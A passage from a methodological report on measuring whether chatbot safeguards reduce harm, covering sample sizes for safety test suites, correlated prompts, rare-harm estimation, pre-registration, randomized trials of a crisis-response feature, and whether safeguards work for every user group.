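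Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% in a one-sided test. Power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). AdvBench had 22.6% and HarmBench 18.7%. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

The calculation assumes harm rates based on the few published estimates, and only the number of prompts varies by suite. XSTest measures over-refusal and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither measures how often a model gives harmful answers. The exact percentages are therefore rough, but a few hundred prompts are still too few to show that a safeguard halved an already uncommon harm. The same suites are better at bounding one system's harm rate, since seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance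 of falsely certifying a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

Kaur's formula assumes that each version gets its own prompts. Both versions should instead answer the same prompts, which often lets the operator use fewer. Testers then look only at the conversations where the two versions differ, because a prompt that defeats both or neither doesn't show which is better. Suppose that 1.7% of conversations go wrong either way, 2.3% go wrong only without the feature and 0.5% only with it. The operator then needs about 670 conversations, each run on both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for paired comparisons of language models, and *evalci* (2026) is standalone software that calculates how many prompts a planned comparison needs.

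Comparing many versions creates the opposite problem of too many false alarms. If the operator compares all 31 combinations of five protective layers with the unprotected chatbot and none has any effect, the chance that at least one looks significant could be as high as 80%. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, counting even those that nobody plans to publish. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended the paired formulas to any number of models and applied them to six models that had answered the same 1,497 questions. Claims that one model outranked another were sound only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

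### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these figures assume that prompts are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often start from a few templates and reword them. If the chatbot handles one version of a prompt well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each rewording adds less information than a new prompt would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

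1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 3.4, or about 29% of the nominal size.

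If the operator's 1,450 conversations came from 58 templates with 25 rewordings each, they would be worth about 426 independent ones. Restoring the lost power would take about 4,930 conversations with 25 rewordings per template, or 2,030 with five. Adding more rewordings of the same 58 templates would help very little, because at this correlation they can never be worth more than 580 independent conversations. The money is usually better spent on new situations.

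Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests with no failures. If 520 prompts in families of 25 produce no failures, a statistical model that allows for the same correlation puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2%, twice the 0.57% that the rule of three gives. Kaur warns against simply putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

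Several studies have found overlap in real test sets:

- *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to others in the set. At a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.
- *FUSE* (2026) checked its own 200 questions on dangerous biology and chemistry and counted 162 after removing near-duplicates. That makes its confidence intervals about 11% too narrow, a fairly minor problem.
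- Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found clusters of related prompts in every benchmark they checked. On four sets of attacks, standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by 1.3 to 5.6 times, which sometimes changed how two models compared.

So the 0.57% bound is too optimistic for AdvBench itself, even though AdvBench has exactly 520 prompts.

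Asking the same prompt several times also creates families. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful answers. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw out a harmful answer. The share of answers that are harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated from the report. In nine reports that AI companies published about their models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and no report described how closely related its prompts were.

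Repeating prompts is still worthwhile for learning how a system handles those particular prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from the score it would get across the wider population of similar questions. The second score is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have been harder. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without any clear difference in the wider population. Claims about safeguards nearly always concern the wider population.

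Even a large and varied test set can be unlike real conversations. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found, on two measures of textual similarity, that the test prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the real messages. A system could have no failures on the test prompts but fail often on real ones, and adding similar prompts would not reveal this.

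Kaur notes an important limit to this comparison. The real messages came from ordinary use, and the two test sets imitate people seeking harmful help, so some difference was inevitable. The test sets might closely resemble real attackers' messages, but Kaur knew of no large public collection to check them against. The finding matters more for the operator, whose users are mostly ordinary people. The operator should sample test conversations from real traffic, with suitable privacy protection, or at least check its invented ones against that traffic.

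### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that an affordable test is unlikely to catch one. A company that can run at most 100,000 independent prompts may want to distinguish a dangerous failure rate from a safe rate half as high. If the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds that the system is dangerous. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about 14,000 times daily.

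When the outcome of concern is rare, testers can also count a more common one. For example, they could score partial help with a weapon as well as complete instructions. More responses would then count as failures, so the same number of prompts would be more informative. But partial help is a proxy, and a safeguard that reduces it might still leave the complete instructions available to anyone who persists.

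A company can also use a method that better separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of skilled testers would draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure isn't evidence either way. This is why Kaur thinks that a success rate alone is a poor measure of a red team. To learn the 90% figure, a company has to try the team on a system known to be dangerous, and few companies publish that check. The 10% figure is harder to get because it requires a system known to be acceptable.

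When a tester sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole attempt counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester.

The third approach estimates small probabilities directly. When a chatbot answers a prompt safely, it may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of answering harmfully. Across 10,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed on small models that two ways of estimating such probabilities did better than plain sampling.

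Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. For each of several hundred prompts, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer. They then plotted the ten highest chances, suitably transformed, against how rare such prompts were. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which they extended to forecast the highest chance among tens of thousands of prompts.

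One method used results from 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of tests, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures in 900 prompts would often have found none, leaving only the rule of three's upper bound of 0.33%.

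The forecasts depend on real prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, and on attackers not adapting to the system's replies. They are also based on only ten points, so a different set of 900 prompts could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of particular sentences or keywords, which is quicker than judging whole answers but a less direct measure of real harm.

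*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. Researchers alter the model to give harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model writes some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original would, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly, though it can miss any kind of harm that the altered model doesn't produce. This research is at an early stage, and its estimates for chosen prompts don't establish that a deployed system is safe.

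When none of these methods works, Kaur recommends that a company state that clean test results can't settle the question and name the other evidence it relies on. For the rarest and worst harms, this is more honest than testing another thousand prompts.

### Deciding the rules before seeing the results

Power calculations are valid only if the testers don't change the test in response to early results. Suppose the operator checks the results after each 20% of the conversations and stops as soon as the difference looks significant. If the feature does nothing, the chance of finding a significant difference anyway rises from 5% to about 14%.

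Stopping early is only one of many choices that can change a result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. The experiment was run in 2,430 ways, varying choices such as the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked a few consistent results from different models and presented them as a robust finding. Trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can do this without noticing.

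The remedy is pre-registration, which means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. Medicine has the longest experience with it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes in advance, and 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later had registered, and two found a benefit on the main outcome. Twelve of those 25 reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without registration nearly half could have announced a success.

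Registration coincided with other changes, so it may not account for the whole drop. Fewer good new drugs may have remained to be found, for example. But the 12 trials with a favourable secondary result are fairly direct evidence of how much choice researchers would have had without registration.

For a test of an AI safeguard, Vaccaro's template would have the operator record the exact model version, the full wording of its instructions, the main outcome, the statistical test, the threshold for success and the rule for discarding bad replies. If an AI model does the grading, the plan fixes that model and its instructions too. It also says how many versions the operator tried during development, since the fifteenth wording of a prompt may have survived because it gave the desired answer. For the crisis feature, the central part might read:

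> Both versions will answer the same 1,450 new conversations, no two from the same template. The main outcome is the share of conversations containing a harmful reply, scored by graders who don't know which version wrote each reply. The operator will launch the feature if it lowers that share and the 95% interval for the reduction excludes zero, unless more than 0.5% of ordinary conversations receive a needless crisis message. Nobody will look at the results before the last conversation is scored.

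*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that testers should record the result they expect, which here would be the clinicians' estimate.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase procedure in which testers register their plan after the third phase, then collect and analyse the data. They can depart from the plan, but must explain every departure in a final report. The registration can be private or open only to a trusted reviewer, which matters for safety tests because developers could train on published prompts, and some prompts are dangerous in themselves.

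Official testing guidance is still lacking for safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells testers to define in advance what they are measuring and to check that they have enough items, but its scope excludes safeguard testing.

A company could still run a test in secret and register it only if the result is good. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet and running it when the next eligible model comes out, because results that depend on lucky choices often fail to carry over to a new model. The operator could register a test in the same way and run it the next time its supplier updates the chatbot's model, although a failure might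 then mean only that the feature suits the old model better. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep the test prompts, so that the company can't prepare for them in advance.

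## Running trials with people

Even a well-planned test on 1,450 conversations per version ends when the chatbot replies. The person reading the reply may then ring the helpline, ignore the number, or close the app and never come back, and graders can't tell from the transcript which happened.

People can understand a safeguard and still act as they would have without it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a June 2026 research review that distinguishes between doubting an AI's answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and then acting differently. The review found that warnings about made-up answers had weak and mixed effects. Most of the studies measured how much people relied on the AI, and fewer measured doubt or checking directly. For the crisis feature to work, the user similarly has to read the message, take it as kindly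 meant, call, get through, and benefit from talking.

Simply watching what happens to users who have the safeguard would mislead the operator. Users who saw a crisis message would have made more suicide attempts than users who didn't, because the feature shows the message to people in danger. When people choose a safeguard for themselves, the bias instead makes it look more effective than it is, because someone who switches on reminders to take a break is probably already trying to cut down.

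Random assignment avoids both biases. It makes the two groups similar on average in how ill, lonely or determined they are, and in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the safeguard probably caused the difference.

### What makes a trial believable

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out five principles and 33 guidelines, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Four of the principles are kinds of validity (the extent to which a study supports a particular type of conclusion), and the fifth concerns openness.

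| Principle | Question | How a trial of the crisis feature could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture what matters? | It counts clicks on a helpline link as "getting help" |
| Internal validity | Did the safeguard cause the difference? | Distressed users quit one group more often than the other |
| External validity | Which people and settings does the result apply to? | It enrols only adults who write in English |
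| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there an effect, and how large and certain is it? | It measures 30 outcomes and reports the best one |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work? | The operator publishes neither its data nor the model version |

Doing well on one principle can't make up for failing another. A flawless comparison of clicks on a link is what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question".

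Many of the guidelines are ordinary good practice, such as naming one main outcome in advance and hiding from graders which group produced what. A more demanding one sets the false-alarm rate for new claims at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that rate, the operator's test would need about 2,460 conversations per version rather than 1,450. The stricter rate makes sense for claims that a safeguard helps, but it's a poor rule for detecting harm because a damaging feature would run longer before anyone acted. An operator could reasonably use 0.5% for benefits and 5% for harms.

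Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials, as the paper acknowledges. The guidelines also focus on trials of access to AI, in which one group has a tool and the other does not, whereas in a trial of a safeguard, both groups usually have the chatbot and only the protection differs.

### Updates, other chatbots and practised users

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change halfway through a trial, because the company can update its model without telling the researchers. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version. If the supplier forces an update anyway, random assignment keeps the update from being mistaken for an effect of the safeguard, because it reaches both groups on the same day. That mistake was possible in Common Sense Media's before-and-after test of ChatGPT. But the overall result then averages two models and may not be accurate for either, so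 the operator should also report the periods before and after the update separately.

People in the control group aren't given the intervention being tested, but they may find it elsewhere. In a trial of access to AI, they can open a chatbot on their own phones. In a trial of the crisis feature, they might get a careful reply and a helpline number from a competitor's product. If 30% of the control group did so and benefited as much as the treated group, the measured effect would shrink to 70% of the true one, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it.

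The operator should track such use but still compare the groups as chance assigned them, which trial researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. Users who dismissed the crisis message should stay in the analysis, even though they hardly received the safeguard. They probably differ from the rest, perhaps by being angrier or more desperate, and the control group would still contain people like them if they were dropped. The guidelines suggest treating any estimate of the effect among people who followed their assignment as a secondary check.

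Users also differ in skill. An experienced chatbot user may know that rewording a message or opening a new chat avoids the crisis reply, while a newcomer may not. The guidelines recommend measuring people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, because the trial could change their answers. For trials of fewer than 500 people, they also recommend randomizing within each level of experience so that both groups have the same mix of experience.

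The guidelines cite interviews in which 16 experts who had run trials of this kind described these hazards, including fast-changing models, uneven skill with AI, and settings where researchers couldn't prevent the use of outside tools.

### A trial of the crisis feature

Real products already contain something close to the invented feature. Ash, a mental health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations*, has a risk detector that runs separately from the chatbot. One model flags messages that might suggest suicidal thoughts, and a slower one checks them. If it confirms a risk, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. In a trial, this separation would let the operator run the detector on everyone but give the feature to only half of the users.

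Trials should randomly assign users, rather than conversations, to receive the safeguard. Otherwise one person might get it on Monday but not on Tuesday, and Monday's message could affect Tuesday's behaviour. The operator should ask for consent on an ordinary day, since nobody can weigh a consent form in the middle of a crisis. It should then compare only the users whom the detector flags, starting from each user's first flagged conversation. The flagged users in the two groups are alike at that point, but later flags are less reliable because the safeguard may already have changed what people write.

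A trial of a crisis feature would have to include people with suicidal thoughts, because they are the people who need it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that five had excluded them. Excluding them may be sensible in a trial of a new therapy bot.

Both groups would keep the old keyword filter and its helpline banner, but only the treatment group would get the feature. The two groups' screens should otherwise look the same.

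For the main outcome, the operator could use a short questionnaire on distress, sent two weeks after the first flagged conversation. Detecting a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 answers per group at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If 60% of flagged users answer, the trial needs about 2,600 flagged users per group. If the detector flags one consenting user in 200 during the trial, the operator has to enrol just over a million people across both groups. A very large company could do that. A smaller one might recruit people at higher risk through clinics, which is far cheaper, but the result would apply to patients rather than to its ordinary users.

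Suicide attempts would be a better outcome to measure, but they are too rare. If 2% of flagged users attempted suicide within a month and the feature cut that rate by a tenth, the trial would need about 73,000 flagged users per group to detect the reduction.

Attempts therefore count as adverse events, meaning any harm to a participant during the trial, whatever the cause. The operator should list the adverse events it will track in advance: deaths, attempts, emergency treatment, and users who say that a message made them feel worse. It should also ask both groups the same questions at the same times. If it relied on helpline reports, the group that received the number more often might appear to have more attempts only because more of its members had told somebody. The guidelines also treat uneven dropout as a possible sign of harm. If 30% of the control group and 45% of the feature group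 stopped answering, the scores of those who stayed could make the feature look better than it is.

Researchers who learn that a participant is in danger have to act, whichever group that person is in. They have to accept that phone calls from trained staff will narrow the difference between the groups, because the calls are themselves a safeguard and both groups receive them.

An independent committee should review adverse events on fixed dates and decide whether to stop the trial. It should require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. For example, it might stop for harm if chance would produce such a large excess of serious events in the feature group at most one time in 20, but stop early for benefit only if chance would produce such a large benefit at most one time in 1,000. With several reviews, the looser rule will sometimes end a trial of a harmless feature. The Cardiac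 Arrhythmia Suppression Trial ended early for the two heart drugs that were killing patients, and a stricter rule for harm would have kept more people on them.

Two weeks is long enough to see whether a crisis has passed, but not whether users have stopped confiding in anyone. The operator should ask again after three and six months, which would be unusual in this field. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of chatbots in mental healthcare, none of which reported following people for longer than 12 weeks.

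### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The best-known long trial of chatbot use compared product designs rather than safeguards. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition combined a chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, and the researchers measured their loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

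The trial detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared consistently worse, whatever their assigned condition.

The trial could have missed small effects. Each condition had about 109 people, so the three conditions that shared a mode, such as text, had about 327 in total. By the usual formula, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, before any gain in precision from adjusting for starting scores. So large differences between voice and text are unlikely, at least over four weeks.

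The finding about heavy use is harder to interpret because nobody was assigned to use the chatbot more, and lonelier people may have chosen to. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported some effects of voice and topic after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But people chose how long to use it after random assignment, so adjusting for usage partly undoes the randomization. The later finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

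None of the nine conditions was meant to reduce harm, and everyone in the trial used a chatbot. If all nine conditions had made people lonelier or less lonely by the same amount, comparing them would not have shown the effect.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but with roughly 90 people per group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation. The findings may also not apply to people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot, because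 participants were paid and had to chat for only ten minutes a day.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is an obvious reason to limit long sessions. Researchers could test this safeguard by assigning half of the users to a version that encourages them to stop after an hour.

### Trials of the safeguards themselves

Few trials randomly assign people to a safeguard, and the most careful ones have tested warning labels. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warning banners above a flattering chatbot. They registered their plan in advance and recruited about 700 people per group.

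The plain AI label made no detectable difference, but the evidence on the two blunter warnings is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Those warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to 0.19 and 0.20. Both exceed 0.15, the smallest effect the team thought would matter, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Nine of the warnings' effects on how people saw the chatbot were statistically significant at the 5% level, but only three would pass the 0.5% threshold in the trial guidelines: both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals, and one reduced the rated quality of its replies.

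Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving the chatbot itself, but no group in their trial talked to a less flattering one, so the trial can't show how much more that improvement would achieve than a label. They also measured people's views right after an eight-message conversation and did not follow up later.

California requires companion chatbots to show minors break prompts, which are pop-ups that suggest a pause after a long session, but no trial of these prompts with chatbot users seems to have been published.

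The evidence on crisis guardrails comes mostly from simulated conversations and users' own accounts, and reviewers can make it sound stronger than it is. In *ChatGPT as therapy*, for example, Collins, Lekkas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,594 Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for mental health. They coded each post for the presence or absence of 33 items, such as positive feelings or a personal benefit, and mapped which items tended to occur together. Positive experiences were among the most common items, but users also reported serious drawbacks, including restrictions that could harm them or make their symptoms worse. Shankar and colleagues write that this study provided "evidence that guardrails paradoxically worsened outcomes", which sounds like the result of a trial.

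The study shows that some users felt harmed by ChatGPT's restrictions. It had no comparison group without the restrictions, so it can't show that they worsened anyone's outcome. The posts also can't show how often users feel harmed, because people cut off by a guardrail while in distress have a reason to write about it, and those it helped may never notice.

The complaint is plausible enough to justify a trial. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, another review, also reports that models have sometimes ended high-risk conversations abruptly and without explanation, leaving users feeling abandoned. An operator that currently ends such conversations could assign half of its flagged users to a version that gives the helpline number and continues the conversation.

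Studies of purpose-built mental health chatbots don't show whether safeguards reduce risk. The three randomized trials in Shankar and colleagues' review, with 210, 865 and 40 participants, tested whether a chatbot relieved depression or anxiety, not whether a safeguard made it safer. Olisaeloka and colleagues looked for safety measures in the 21 studies they reviewed. Most of the chatbots had at least one technical safeguard, but only two studies reported formally monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was.

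Both studies that monitored for problems found some. The developers of the chatbot Woebot recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. In a trial of another chatbot, Therabot, supervising clinicians had to step in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice. It is therefore hard to treat the lack of reported problems in the other studies as a sign of safety.

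Olisaeloka and colleagues also conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection appeared to consistently outperform simpler ones. That may be true, but the studies tested different chatbots with different people and varied in how carefully they looked for failures. The closest to a direct comparison involves Limbic Care, a chatbot that passes conversations through an extra layer of software to detect emotional states and support safety. Clinicians rated the system more highly with the layer than without it, but their ratings were an early check on the design and did not measure patient outcomes.

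### Withholding a safeguard

Medical researchers usually consider it acceptable to withhold a treatment while informed people are genuinely unsure whether it helps. The same reasoning can justify giving a safeguard to only half of the people in crisis, even if the operator believes it protects them, because confidence alone doesn't settle whether it works, as the heart drugs showed. But nobody should run a trial in which half of the users can get instructions for suicide, because there is no real doubt that blocking those instructions is right.

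Companies routinely test product changes on some users without asking, but people in crisis are owed more protection. The trial guidelines call for ethics board review, active consent rather than a pre-ticked box, and questions to check that users understood. They also suggest that, once the study ends, the control group be offered access to what the other group received.

The choice of control group matters as much as consent. In the invented example, the operator could switch off the keyword filter for the control group and compare the feature with nothing. This trial would need 1,450 risky conversations per group, or about three days at 1,000 a day. But the control group would get 58 harmful replies, about 30 more than with the filter left on.

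The design described above, in which everyone keeps the filter and half also get the feature, is slower. It needs 16,400 conversations per group, or about 33 days, and somewhat more if the same users keep coming back. The control group would get about 66 more harmful replies than if it had the feature, so this trial leaves more harm unprevented in total. But nobody loses protection they already had, and the trial tests the choice the operator actually faces. Most people would probably find this design easier to defend to the participants.

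Another option is a staggered release, in which the operator gives the safeguard to a random quarter of users and adds another random quarter at each step until everyone has it. Users who don't have it yet serve as the control group. The operator has to compare users within each step, since a holiday or a model update could change the harm rate from one step to the next. The order also has to be random, because if paying customers went first, the trial would partly be comparing people who pay with people who don't.

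On these figures, a staggered release prevents slightly less harm than a trial that splits users in half, even though it sounds kinder. The two groups are the same size at only one of the four steps, and the last step has no control group, so the release has to run for about 53 days to be as informative as 33 days of an even split. If the feature works, the staggered release would prevent about 132 harmful replies over those 53 days, compared with about 145 for a 33-day even split followed by a launch to everyone. The main advantage of the staggered release is that if the feature backfires, only a quarter of users have it for the first 13 days, and the operator can withdraw it before giving it to more users.

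Once everyone has the feature, the operator can no longer separate its slower effects from those of other changes. The operator could keep a random 5% of consenting users on the filter alone for six months, with the same committee watching for harm, and then offer them the feature too.

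## Showing that the safeguard works for every group of intended users

In the invented example, the fall in harmful replies from 4% to 2.2% is an average over all users. Suppose 80% of users write to the chatbot in English, and risky conversations divide in the same way. Suppose also that the crisis-response feature works very well for these users but makes things worse for everyone else, perhaps because its careful replies are stilted in their languages and the helpline's staff speak only English.

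| Users | Harm rate without the feature | Harm rate with it | Change at 1,000 risky conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in English (80%) | 4% | 1.5% | 20 fewer harmful replies |
| Write in other languages (20%) | 4% | 5% | 2 more |
| Everyone | 4% | 2.2% | 18 fewer |

The average is correct, since 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.2%. But the worst-group result, the safeguard's effect in the group it helps least or harms most, is a rise of one percentage point.

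The operator would probably not notice. The earlier formula for the number of conversations per version, with a two-sided test and 80% power, gives these sizes for the average effect and for the rise in the smaller group:

7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.022 × 0.978) ÷ 0.018² ≈ 1,450

7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

If the operator runs 1,450 conversations per version, only about 290 will come from the smaller group, with about 12 harmful replies expected among them without the feature and 14 or 15 with it. This test has about an 8% chance of detecting the increase in harmful replies, and its 95% interval for the change in the harmful reply rate would typically run from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.4. To get 6,700 conversations per version from the smaller group by sampling users at random, the operator would need nearly 34,000 per version in total.

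### Airbags

Airbags also protected some people and harmed others. Engineers designed the first front airbags to protect an unbelted man of average size in a severe head-on crash. The bag had to inflate within 0.05 seconds, at 140 to 200 miles per hour, and inflation at that speed killed children and small adults in some crashes.

In *Association of First- and Second-Generation Air Bags with Front Occupant Death*, Olson, Cummings and Rivara studied 128,208 people involved in fatal US crashes between 1990 and 2002. They compared people in the same car, with and without an airbag in front of them, so that differences in speed or vehicle could not explain the results. First-generation airbags lowered the risk of death for front-seat occupants by 10% overall but raised it by 66% for children under six (95% confidence interval 20% to 130%).

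Only 164 of the nearly 29,000 people behind first-generation airbags in the study were children under six, so their extra risk hardly affected the average. *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 296 confirmed deaths from front airbags up to January 2009, including 191 children. NHTSA counted 53 such deaths in 1997, including 31 children.

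Carmakers responded by redesigning the airbag. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, many later models inflated 20% to 35% less forcefully, and front airbags have been compulsory in new passenger vehicles since the 1999 model year. A bad result for the group that fares worst can be a reason to repair a safeguard that helps most people, and the operator could start with its translations and helpline.

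### Naming the groups in advance

The registered plan should name the groups. If the operator instead checks 20 separate groups after seeing the results, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference even if the feature does nothing.

The list of user groups should come from the people the operator offers the chatbot to, including any who are missing from its test data. It can then follow the steps the feature needs to work. The feature has to recognise signs of danger, which slang or a less common language can hide. The user has to understand the reply, which depends on age and literacy. The helpline has to be usable, which depends on the user's country and whether they can hear.

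Medical device makers already test their products with each group of users. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, asks for at least 15 test participants from each distinct user population in its 2016 final guidance on human factors (how people use a device). Populations are distinct if they perform different tasks with the device or have characteristics that would probably change how they interact with it. The FDA treats children as distinct from adults, and professionals as distinct from lay users. Participants should include people with the limitations that a device's patients tend to have, such as poor sight or nerve damage among people with diabetes. The manufacturer's own staff should not normally take part.

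Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If a tenth of teenagers would misread the crisis message, a session with 15 of them has a 79% chance of including at least one who does. But if all 15 read it correctly, the true rate of misreading could still be about 18%. The operator could use sessions like these to fix the message for each group before the main test, which would still need thousands of conversations to measure harm.

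Some groups are defined by a temporary state. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play six people in suicidal crisis, among them teenagers, young adults and an elderly widow. Each character had one version with suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan. The study ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots. Another AI model marked harmful behaviours in the replies, finding an average of 15.1 per conversation for the companion apps and 5.0 for the general chatbots. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots.

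The results varied by character and stage. With teenagers who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours and the general chatbots 4.2. With the widow who had a plan, the averages were 29.2 and 7.7. Public concern has centred on teenagers, but an operator that added only teenagers to its test would have missed this worse case. When the user had a plan, the share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3. An operator of a crisis feature should therefore test the feature separately for people with a plan.

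This study tested finished products, so it can't show which safeguard, if any, made the general chatbots perform better. It ran only ten conversations for each combination of product, character and stage. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the paper reports no human check of the AI's grading of the transcripts.

### Testing whether the effect differs between groups

The operator can test directly whether the feature's effect differs between groups, which statisticians call a test for interaction. In the example, the harm rate falls by 2.5 points in one group and rises by 1 point in the other, so the effects differ by 3.5 points. With 1,450 conversations per version, the test would detect that difference 47% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,200, compared with the 34,000 needed to prove the harm itself. Detecting a difference would suggest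 that the average doesn't describe everyone, but it wouldn't show on its own that anybody is worse off.

The example is unusually favourable because the two effects point in opposite directions. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between the groups' effects that is as large as the average effect takes about four times as many conversations as detecting the average effect.

Checking each group's result for significance cannot replace this test, because differences in significance often reflect only differences in group size. A test with 290 conversations per version would miss even a full 2.5-point benefit more than half the time. If the feature has a significant effect among people who write in English but not among the others, the operator might wrongly conclude that it helps only the first group.

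Whether a safeguard seems to work equally well for every group can depend on whether the operator measures absolute or relative reductions. Suppose a safeguard cuts harmful replies from 4% to 2.2% for adults and from 8% to 4.4% for teenagers. The relative reduction is 45% for both groups, but the absolute reduction is twice as large for teenagers. Even with the safeguard, teenagers still get harmful replies at a higher rate than adults did without it. The operator should choose the measure in advance and publish all four rates.

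### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

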